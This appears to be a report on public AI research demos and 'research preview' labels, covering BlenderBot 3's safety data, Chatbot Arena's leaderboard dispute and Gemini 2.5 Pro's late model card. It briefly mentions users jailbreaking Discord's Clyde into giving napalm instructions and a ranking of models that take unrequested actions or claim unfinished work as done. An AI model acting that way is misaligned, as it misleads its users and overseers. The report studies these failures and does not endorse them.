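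Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, and a scale can confirm it. Moral questions have no such check, and majorities have often been wrong about them. They point to past justifications of slavery and to present-day prejudice against Roma, which most people in some parts of Europe share. Societies correct such views through argument and dissent, but when a model gives the average opinion, there is no person to argue with. The crowdworkers can answer only for their own judgements, not for a new verdict that software has assembled from thousands of them.

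Some of the data was not about morality. For example, Delphi answered "It's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not really unethical.

Jiang and colleagues changed the project considerably in response to criticism of this kind. In the first version of their paper, they had dismissed applying ethical theories to real situations as "arbitrary and simplistic", and Talat and colleagues complained that the paper represented almost exclusively the views of computer scientists. For the revised version, Jiang and colleagues added Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Canada, as an author, included a section on counterarguments, and based the project on the work of John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. He later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgements,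 since widely held beliefs can be unjust.

In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi predicts judgements and does not prescribe a moral truth. But they accept that crowdsourced opinion needs correcting, and test two ways of doing so. One is Delphi+, and the other combines Delphi's verdicts with ten explicit rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer with the fewest contradictions. The version with rules did 3.7% better on hostile queries from the demo and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. They conclude that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions, and leave society to debate whether a successor ever should.

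This answers the complaint about averaging better than the one about accountability. A team that chooses which opinions to correct is making its own moral choices and should be willing to defend them. But Talat and colleagues' preferred alternative seems too simple. They compare good safety measures to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics, whereas even a content filter depends on somebody's values. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi, after a little extra training, detected hate speech better than the models they compared it with.

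The objection applies most strongly to the demo, because it gave members of the public verdicts on their own questions. When a paper reports that a model matches crowdworkers' opinions 92.8% of the time, readers will understand this as a fact about the model. AI2 could have reduced the problem by wording each answer as a prediction, such as "most of our crowdworkers would probably call this wrong", though this would not have improved the underlying opinions.

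### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for conversation on any subject, on 5 August 2022. It could search the internet and remember what a user had told it. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that they wanted conversations with ordinary users because paid testers follow instructions, and so may not discuss what other people would choose to.

Meta had prepared for trouble more thoroughly than AI2. It restricted the demo to adults in the United States who accepted terms allowing the company to release their conversations for research. Users could tick a box to withhold any conversation, and Meta displayed a permanent banner warning that the model had problems. Meta used a filter and a list of offensive words to screen both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. It gave prewritten answers to messages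 about self-harm or medical subjects such as covid.

Users could give each of BlenderBot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate", and the bot apologised. It did not learn from these reactions immediately. The team planned to retrain it in batches, after looking for users who were trying to corrupt the data.

The researchers knew that the model could still produce unsafe replies. Without the filter, automatic checks flagged 27.8% of its replies as unsafe in the most hostile test conversations, compared with 1.1% in safe ones. Their launch paper also included examples of conversations that had got past the filter.

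Before the main launch, Meta tried the site on a small number of people who came through advertisements. They flagged about 15 of the large model's 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the visitors who arrived after the press coverage were much more hostile and set off the filter more often. Many wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A small, quiet trial of the kind Andrew Ng recommended after Galactica can find many faults, but it may not show what happens once a demo is in the news.

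Within days, journalists got BlenderBot to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 US election. Joelle Pineau, who later explained Galactica's closure, defended the demo in an update to Meta's announcement. She acknowledged that some replies were painful to see but argued that public demos were important for making conversational systems robust enough to become products.

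The later paper provides some evidence for her view. The original filter scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on standard safety tests, which mostly use conversations with paid workers. On messages from the public demo it scored 51. After the team retrained it on some of those messages, it scored 98. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the original filter had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise, so the only ones left in the data were those it had missed. Even so, the public found failures that the existing tests had not prepared the filter for.

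### How many offensive replies did people see?

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between BlenderBot's launch and 17 November 2022. Three paid raters judged each message in a sample, and the majority decided. Multiplying the share judged inappropriate by the total number of messages gives an estimate of how many inappropriate replies BlenderBot sent.

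| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 | 227,637 |
| Messages from the bot | 1,962,639 | 799,604 | 2,762,243 |
| Inappropriate, according to raters | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Implied number of inappropriate messages | about 11,600 | about 19,200 | about 30,400 |
| Flagged by users as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% | about 0.1% |

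The implied numbers do not quite add up because the published percentages are rounded. The small sample creates a more important uncertainty. Raters saw only about 6,000 of the bot's messages, and the 1.1% rests on roughly 65 inappropriate ones. If the sample was random, the true total of inappropriate messages could reasonably lie between 23,000 and 38,000. Any in conversations that users chose not to share would add to that total.

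The 26% of conversations in the adversarial group account for roughly 60% of the inappropriate replies. The grouping is too crude to show that most of the people who saw offensive material had asked for it. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they describe as relatively arbitrary. With a cut-off of 1%, the group grows to 47% of conversations and accounts for about 90% of the inappropriate replies. The filter also cannot detect motives, so it might flag someone describing abuse they had suffered. Even with the 5% cut-off, about 11,600 inappropriate replies went to people having standard conversations, or one for every 14 of those conversations.

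Users reported very few of these replies. They flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, but raters judged 45.8% of those to be good. That leaves about 1,230 that raters considered bad for any reason, including being off topic, so users correctly applied the "inappropriate" label to at most about 4% of the estimated 30,400 inappropriate replies. They may have reported some others as "nonsensical" or "off topic", and users and raters can fairly disagree about what is offensive, but neither explanation seems likely to account for such a large gap.

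The flags were also a poor guide to where inappropriate replies occurred. Raters found them four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, but users flagged replies at almost the same rate in both. One likely reason is that people who have worked hard to get an offensive reply are pleased with it and don't want to flag it. Others may close the page without flagging anything.

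A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a demo is behaving well. Users flagged about 0.1% of BlenderBot's replies as inappropriate, while raters put the rate at 1.1%. Yet many teams running small demos rely on complaints alone to learn about failures. Reading a random sample of the logs is slower, but even a few hundred messages would give a team a better idea of common faults. Reports are still useful for finding particular failures, especially rare ones that a small sample would miss.

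### What retraining achieved

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to build an improved model, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained a separate model to predict whether raters would call a message good or bad, and used it to label all the messages. They then trained BlenderBot to imitate its good replies and avoid its bad ones. In an experiment with a smaller version, adding everything users had typed to the training data without sorting it reduced the estimated share of good replies from about 83% to 79%.

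Raters judged 94.4% of the new model's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. This is a clear improvement, but the test covered only 213 conversations, all of which the team had classed as safe up to that point. It left out the hostile conversations that had produced most of the inappropriate replies.

Xu and colleagues tested the smaller model in hostile conversations. After it learned from good and bad replies, its share of safe responses in the most hostile group fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The share rose to 99.8% once the team trained the model specifically to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. The team's own filter judged which responses were safe, so human raters might have given lower scores.

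The public also tried the new model, in a comparison covering 957 conversations. Users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and flagged 0.07% as inappropriate, down from 0.15%. They called slightly more of its replies nonsensical. Because so few people gave feedback, these differences deserve less weight than the raters' results.

Meta released about 5.9 million messages from the demo, with identifying details removed by software, so that outside researchers could try other methods. Academics had no access to comparable records from commercial chatbots, and Xu and colleagues considered this a major reason for running the demo.

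### Why did these two survive?

Good warnings cannot fully explain why BlenderBot and Delphi stayed online. BlenderBot had warnings from the start, but AI2 added Delphi's only after the criticism began, and Galactica closed despite a warning on every result. BlenderBot's and Delphi's answers were also not much less offensive than those of the withdrawn demos.

A more plausible difference is that both teams could use their demos' failures. A racist verdict from Delphi embarrassed AI2, but it was also an example of what the researchers were studying, and they could have crowdworkers correct it. Meta had built BlenderBot's demo to collect bad replies and had told users so. Galactica's demo had no button for reporting errors, so when the model invented a reference, Meta had no organised way to learn from the mistake. The contrast is especially informative because Meta withdrew Galactica only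 three months after deciding to keep BlenderBot online.

The form of the output probably also helped. Delphi's verdicts were a few words long, and BlenderBot's replies went to one person at a time, unlike Tay's public tweets or Galactica's realistic papers. People shared screenshots of the worst answers, but usually as examples of a machine going wrong.

Keeping a demo online and improving it also took money. Stanford had asked visitors to report Alpaca's failures too, but it lacked the means to keep the demo running. AI2 and Meta could afford the servers, the crowdworkers and the staff to retrain their models.

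AI2 also kept more control over its model than the builders of Galactica or Alpaca did. On the project's code page, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues ask people to write to the lead author if they want the Delphi model, so closing the demo would have cut off most access to the model. Meta let anyone download the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3 but required an application for the largest.

There are only five cases, so none of these explanations is certain. Whether a demo stayed online is also weak evidence of how much offensive material it produced. BlenderBot's estimated 30,400 inappropriate replies equal almost a third of all the tweets Tay posted. Tay's tweets were public, so journalists could count them, but the scale of BlenderBot's inappropriate replies became clear only because Meta paid people to read the logs and published the results.

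## What does science gain from the public's use of a demo?

BlenderBot 3's logs contained failures that Meta's tests with paid workers had missed. Mollen (2025) argues more generally, in *LLMs beyond the lab*, that researchers cannot learn enough from testing in advance about how a language model will behave in real use, so they also have to study it there.

Mollen considers two ways of learning about a model before people start using it. The first is benchmarking, or scoring the model on a standard set of tasks. A benchmark can miss abilities that nobody thought to test for, and its results may not carry over to the places where people will use the model. It may also fail to measure what it is meant to measure, since some tests of "fairness" or "safety" have no clear philosophical basis. And no test of a model can detect effects that are not properties of the model, such as lost jobs. The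 second is forecasting, in which experts try to predict a technology's effects. Mollen thinks society is too complicated for confident predictions, and he cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's worry that forecasters may dwell on dramatic but unlikely scenarios.

These problems affect most technologies, but Mollen argues that they are worse for language models. The models are too big for anyone to understand fully, and larger ones may have abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers dispute whether such jumps in ability are real or come from the way people measure them. Mollen's argument holds in both cases, because nobody has a complete list of what a large model can do.

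This is a good argument for testing outside the laboratory, but it isn't enough to justify opening a demo to everyone. Several of Mollen's examples involve small or known groups and didn't require a public web page: New York City's public schools tried language models for lesson planning, the US Department of Defense compared five models on tasks such as finding internal information, and a research team sent phishing emails to 112 Harvard students.

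Mollen also reports van de Poel's argument that harm from real-world research should be relatively minor because the research is small and closely watched. That fits a trial in a few schools much better than a demo as popular as Delphi. Mollen doubts that early warnings will always lead to repairs, since engineers can't redesign a language model after one bad outcome as they might a toaster, and many testers only rent access to someone else's model. Meta improved BlenderBot's filter with the public's messages, but it owned the whole system.

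### Open public or consenting panel?

The main alternative to an open demo is a consenting panel, a group of people whom researchers recruit, inform and usually pay to use a system in their daily lives. A panel is better for many questions. For example, a team studying whether a tool helps nurses write clearer notes needs to know which users are nurses and to question them afterwards, and it can't do either through an anonymous web page.

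An open demo's advantage in finding rare failures is mostly that it saves money. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a team needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A popular demo can collect that many quickly, but a panel of 500 people could also do it with 60 conversations each.

Researchers can't easily pay people to behave as if nobody had recruited them. Panel members know that a researcher will read what they type, so few will ask for help with cheating or talk about their sex lives. A team can hire people to attack its model, but it has to guess which kinds of attack to ask for. It also has to decide whom to recruit, and will probably leave out groups it didn't think of.

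Visitors to an open demo can give consent, just as members of a research panel can. The best-known public collections of chatbot conversations all come from people who had agreed to some form of recording. The main differences from a panel are that these people came without being recruited, asked their own questions and remained largely unknown to the researchers.

### Three collections

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a free website run by LMSYS, a research organisation with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme.

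The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. If they are equal, each model should win half the time, and if a is greater than b by 1, A should win about 73% of the time. The computer looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if voters never saw them paired, as long as a chain of other opponents connects them.

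Chiang and colleagues compare Chatbot Arena's data with a collection from the AI company Anthropic. Chatbot Arena's first 243,329 conversations came from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each, while Anthropic's 338,704 came from 143 people, or nearly 2,400 each. Chatbot Arena's prompts were also five times as long on average, at 95 tokens against 19, probably in part because people with a real task paste in the document or code they are working on. Its users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which suggests that a self-selected crowd can still judge answers sensibly.

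Other researchers have since copied the method. *DSArena* (2026), which applies it to data analysis, lists earlier versions for computer code and for questions about scientific literature. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the original votes to study whether people's standards rise over time. Many of the models on the site are fixed versions, so the public judged the same model repeatedly over many months without knowing its name. Getting such data from a panel would be very expensive. But the voters also changed during those months, so researchers have to distinguish people who became harder to please from newcomers who were already hard to please.

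The Arena team also published LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations from the site and from an earlier demo of the team's own chatbot, Vicuna. The dataset contains no votes, so it is no use for ranking models, but it has a great deal of text from people who, as *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) points out, knew they were talking to a machine. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used 777,453 of its English conversations to study hostility towards chatbots. Researchers would learn very little about such hostility from people hired to be polite or rude.

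WildChat made the exchange with users more explicit. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put up a page where anyone could use ChatGPT for free if they first agreed to have their transcripts collected. They gathered a million conversations with about 2.5 million turns. They found that the prompts were more varied than those in the other public collections they examined, and that the data covered more languages and more kinds of toxic use. WildChat later supplied material for WildBench, a test with 1,024 tasks taken from real conversations. Chatbot Arena's prompts were likewise used in ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions. A demo's logs can therefore improve benchmarks, which Mollen treats as a separate source of knowledge from real use, and the improvement lasts after the demo has closed.

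**The Asta Interaction Dataset** comes from two research tools at AI2, the institute that built Delphi. PaperFinder searches for scientific papers, and ScholarQA writes short reports with citations. Both are more like maintained services than typical demos, though AI2 also studies how people use them. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) published 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and similar actions. They used a language model to label a random 30,000 of the queries by purpose and style.

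The average query was 17 words long in PaperFinder and 37 in ScholarQA, compared with about 5 in Semantic Scholar, AI2's ordinary search engine for papers. Many people wanted more than a search and asked the tools to write a methods section, find gaps in a field or explain their own experimental results. One user asked for a PhD proposal that would "devour Turnitin detection bots", meaning get past plagiarism software, which a panel member would be unlikely to request in front of the researchers.

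Haddad and colleagues also found behaviour that would be hard to see in an hour's laboratory session. About half of ScholarQA's users went back to earlier reports, typically hours later. Users checked the evidence behind citations 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first. Only 10% of users whose first query ended in a serious error ever returned, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of reports, so the researchers measured success mainly by whether people clicked through to a paper. BlenderBot's users were also reluctant to flag bad replies.

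| Collection | Period | What users agreed to | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | April 2023 to January 2024 | Terms of use that allow public release | About 240,000 votes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | The same site's terms | 1 million conversations |
| WildChat | 2023 to 2024 | Collection of transcripts and technical details of each request, in return for free access | 1 million conversations |
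| Asta | February to August 2025 | "Opt-in" sharing of queries and clicks | 258,935 queries |

Chatbot Arena's users had to accept publication of their data before they could vote. WildChat's users also had to agree before they could chat, but they were more likely to notice the exchange of data for access because it was the whole point of the page.

### Who came, and what they typed

None of these collections is a fair sample of the public, or even of people who use chatbots. In Chatbot Arena's early data, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language was below 2%. Perhaps one visitor in ten contributed to the ranking, since about 90,000 people had voted by January 2024 and Google Analytics had counted more than a million visitors by that March.

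People also behave differently on a site built for comparing models. Chatbot Arena's conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and the English ones in LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged just under two exchanges. Such data contains almost nothing about people who confide in the same chatbot every evening for months, though some of the more serious harms may occur in that kind of use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and sexually explicit prompts tend to come early, so many visitors were apparently testing what the model would refuse.

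The amount of toxic material depends heavily on the site and on the measure. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 3% of requests on Chatbot Arena. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged more than 10% of users' messages. Part of the gap must come from using two detectors, but WildChat's free and fairly anonymous access may also have attracted people who did not want such conversations linked to an account. This traffic is valuable to a team building a filter, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rate of abuse in ordinary use.

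Asta has the opposite weakness. Its users came for help with research, and Haddad and colleagues warn that their findings may be skewed towards the kinds of query that these tools handle well. A panel would have let the researchers ask people who stopped using the tools what they had wanted.

### Personal details, and what users are told

People tell chatbots a good deal about themselves and others. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) searched WildChat for such disclosures and found personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses, in 48% of the translation requests they examined and 16% of the code-editing requests. They also found sensitive subjects that a search for names would miss, including detailed sexual preferences and drug habits.

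The translation figure is more worrying because people who want a letter translated often paste in the whole letter. It may name a relative, a patient or an employer who never agreed to this, and the user's consent does not cover them, however clearly the page words it.

Haddad and colleagues took more care with Asta. They used a language model to find queries that might contain identifying details and dropped them, which removed less than 1% of the total. They also left out all user identifiers so that nobody could assemble one person's queries into a profile. Outsiders therefore can't check the findings on how people change with experience, because that requires knowing which queries came from the same person. Researchers could ease this problem by recruiting a panel of a few hundred people who agree to have their records linked.

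AI2's privacy notice, updated on 1 December 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, lists conducting scientific research and educating the public as its first purpose for using personal data (AI2, 2026). For this purpose AI2 relies mainly on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require asking each person. The condition for publication is stricter, as AI2 may use personal data to create public datasets "where we have an agreement with you or with your consent".

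Two other passages weaken that assurance. Users of the sites must accept binding terms of use, and the notice leaves it unclear whether accepting them counts as "an agreement". AI2 also does not treat de-identified data as personal data and reserves the right to share it with third parties without restriction. A description of someone's rare illness might still identify them after software has removed their name.

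AI2 makes firmer promises to some organisations that use its specialised products. For EarthRanger, a conservation tool, it will not train any AI model on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in. The general part of the notice contains no equivalent promise to people who try a demo. The difference is understandable because organisations, unlike demo visitors, negotiate contracts, but visitors are also less likely to have a lawyer read the notice.

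The notice is several thousand words long and covers topics from newsletters to satellite data. It is fairly open about research, but someone about to use a particular demo would struggle to find out from it whether their question might end up in a public file. They would learn more from one sentence beside the text box. Users can withdraw consent later, but only "with effect for the future", and AI2 cannot recall copies of a dataset that others have already downloaded.

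### The dispute over private testing

By 2025 a high place on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard was valuable publicity for an AI company. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site favoured a few large developers. They had analysed records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

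Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which a developer could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see how each one scored and release only the best. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model can raise its score even when all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck, and the best of ten scores will on average be higher than a single one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

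Arena, as the operators now call themselves, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it is consistent with Singh and colleagues' claim that a developer with many entries can benefit from noise. Arena's stronger answer was that an inflated score falls as people keep voting after a model's release. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

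Singh and colleagues' simulation had suggested much larger gains, though their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen. On the site's chess-style scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead means 64%. Arena's argument about luck seems stronger.

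Private testing also lets a developer choose among versions that really differ. A developer that tries 27 of them can pick the one that Arena's visitors like best, and new votes do not remove that advantage. Arena called this a good thing, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether it is good depends on how closely the tastes of Arena's visitors match what other users need. A chatty answer might win votes without being more accurate. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' first public replies skipped this problem. He thought that letting companies hide their failed attempts encouraged them to game the ranking and deprived everyone else of useful information.

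The two sides also disagreed about access. Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. Singh and colleagues' reply was, in effect, their count of which developers had done so. Both accounts may be right, since a rule open to everyone can still mainly help companies that know about it and have many versions to test.

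Who receives the data may matter more to people who vote on the site. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena objected that they had put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues gave a figure of 8.9% for fully open models, which publish more than their weights, and counted models that release only their weights separately. The two groups total 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

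The prompts are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish how the model would do on the live site. The same training helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model improved mainly on Arena's kind of question.

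Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions and to mark the models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not promise the two strictest changes that Singh and colleagues had proposed, which were to publish every score and to limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena updated its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025) on 27 May, by which time it had collected over 3 million votes. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, repeated the charge that private testing had distorted the ranking.

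### From university demo to company

While this argument was going on, the demo became a business called LMArena, later shortened to Arena. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million the following January. LMArena named the University of California's investment arm as one of the two lead investors in the January round, so the university system where the demo began now has a financial stake in it. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October 2026, valuing the company at $3.1 billion.

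Most of Arena's value comes from what the public types and votes for. In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on its users' judgements. By June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, and users had submitted more than 10 million evaluations (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In this report's terms, the site has gone from a public research demo to a product deployment, though it is still free and visitors still compare two anonymous answers and vote.

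Commercial money has some scientific benefits. It can pay for hosting dozens of models, which is expensive, and Alpaca's short run showed how quickly a university team can run out of funds. Arena has also begun to measure failures that matter for safety. Yang (2026), in a DoNews report on the October funding, describes a new ranking of how often models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or claim to have finished work they have not done. These failures often appear only when people give a model real tasks.

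Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. There is no evidence that paying gets a company a better score, and Arena has a reason to prevent it, since a ranking that people suspected of being for sale would soon lose its value. Still, these payments strengthen the case for publishing every test result, because outsiders could then check for favouritism themselves. People who voted in 2023 were helping a university project that had promised to make its data and code available, but votes now also go into analysis that Arena sells.

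## Does it matter when a company calls a product a "research preview"?

Arena began as a research demo and became a business. Other companies use labels such as "research preview", "experimental" or "beta" for something they already hope to sell. The label may fairly warn users that the system is unfinished, but it may also let a company release the system early and leave users to deal with the consequences.

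### What the labels promise

Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* explains the two labels the company puts on unfinished parts of its chatbot, Claude. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* does the same for Codex, a programming tool, and Google defines its labels on the page where developers choose a Gemini model.

| Company | Label | What it tells users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research preview | Early in development; may change significantly or disappear |
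| Anthropic | Beta | Stable enough for regular use, but still changing |
| OpenAI | Experimental | Unstable; "Use at your own risk" |
| OpenAI | Beta | Ready for broad testing, with small changes to come |
| Google | Experimental | Typically unsuitable for production; may become unavailable |
| Google | Preview | May be used for production; at least two weeks' notice before Google retires it |

"Production" here means a live service that other people depend on. The definitions mainly help developers who need to know whether their own software will break next month. They give the public no information about how often the system gives harmful answers, and none of them limits how many people may use it. They also don't guarantee a system card, which is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, so a preview may come with a thorough one or none at all.

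In 2026 Google was still putting these labels on whole models, and its July list included Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview. Google had already shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro and listed no stable version, so that model apparently never left preview. Anthropic's list covers features instead. In May it had five betas and three research previews, and all three previews were in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A new feature can run on a model that already has a system card, but the card may not cover everything the feature lets the model do.

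A label's meaning can also change. An older copy of Google's documentation, hosted on Apidog, warns that preview models "may not be suitable for production use", but the 2026 page allows production use. When the Gemini app's 2.5 models went from "experimental" to "preview" in May 2025, Google told 9to5Google (2025) that these were just name changes.

### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted "users' feedback" and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, gave technical reasons why this was hard to fix, and warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

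OpenAI gave users a way to report bad answers and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for the best feedback. It particularly wanted examples of harm that could arise in ordinary use, which people hired to attack a model are less likely to find. In an early on-screen notice, OpenAI told visitors that the system was "not intended to give advice" and that its trainers might read their conversations, according to a user's copy in Scrapbox's *ChatGPT*.

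OpenAI's staff seem to have expected a small audience for ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in the launch thread, quoted in Willison (2025). According to The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Business Insider reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later recalled that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, its next model. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven quotes Liam Fedus, a scientist at the company, as saying that they hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

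But OpenAI had commercial reasons too. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an excerpt from a later Atlantic article, says that managers told staff not to describe the release as a product launch, and that some employees worried the company was rushing out something unfinished. Altman went ahead, partly to see how ordinary people would use it and partly to beat a competitor to market. These aims are compatible, but the word "research" described only some of what OpenAI was doing.

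The label "research preview" depended on a forecast of a much smaller audience. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, ten times the highest guess for the first week. By the time it had 100 million monthly users, they could learn very little from the label about what they were using. At OpenAI, "low-key research preview" had become a joke that employees put on laptop stickers.

OpenAI could have kept the preview small with a waiting list. It might have found fewer rare failures, but Meta had improved BlenderBot 3 with fewer than 230,000 conversations. Collecting feedback explains why OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outsiders, but not why it needed 100 million users to keep collecting it.

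Other companies soon used similar language. In April 2023 the messaging platform Discord described its new chatbot, Clyde, as "experimental", and users tricked it into explaining how to make napalm. Raicu, in *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*, noted a growing hope that the word would work as "some kind of talisman". She cited a Bloomberg report in which Google employees said their leaders had decided that the public might forgive the flaws of new products if the company called them experiments. This claim rests on some employees' accounts, not a written policy. Google's documentation from 2025, however, shows that the company had aims besides collecting feedback. Google wrote that it released experimental models partly to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", and that they were available to all users.

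### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 without publishing a model card, and said it beat rival systems on common tests "by meaningful margins". Within days, Google opened the model to all of the Gemini app's hundreds of millions of free users because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", TIME reported.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. She described experimental releases as a limited way to collect feedback before then, though this release does not seem to have been limited.

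Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three voluntary promises that Google had apparently broken:

- At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.
- In October 2023 it accepted a code of conduct from the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, which asks developers to report their systems' capabilities and limitations publicly.
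- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its safety evaluations and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders helped to assess the risks.

The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote make no exception for experimental models. They also set no deadline for the report, which gave Google some room to say that a late report still kept the promise.

A short model card appeared 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google had either not finished its safety tests or decided to withhold the results until the full launch. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". On 28 April it added 17 pages of test results, which showed "significant" but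 not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The results were fairly reassuring, but the public had already been using the model for nearly five weeks.

In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025) argues that once anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whether or not the company calls it experimental. Legal definitions of deployment vary, but the letter concerns Google's voluntary commitments. It asks Google to treat public access as deployment, set a timetable for safety reports, and say who tested each model and when.

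Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) said that its models go through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company also named three private testers to TIME, but acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

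Because of this timing, Google's choice of label could affect whether it had broken a promise. According to the letter, the company had promised in Seoul to test models "before deploying" them, with independent evaluators where appropriate. If the March release was a deployment, the government's testers got the model too late to influence it, but they got it in time if the release was only an experiment and deployment came months later.

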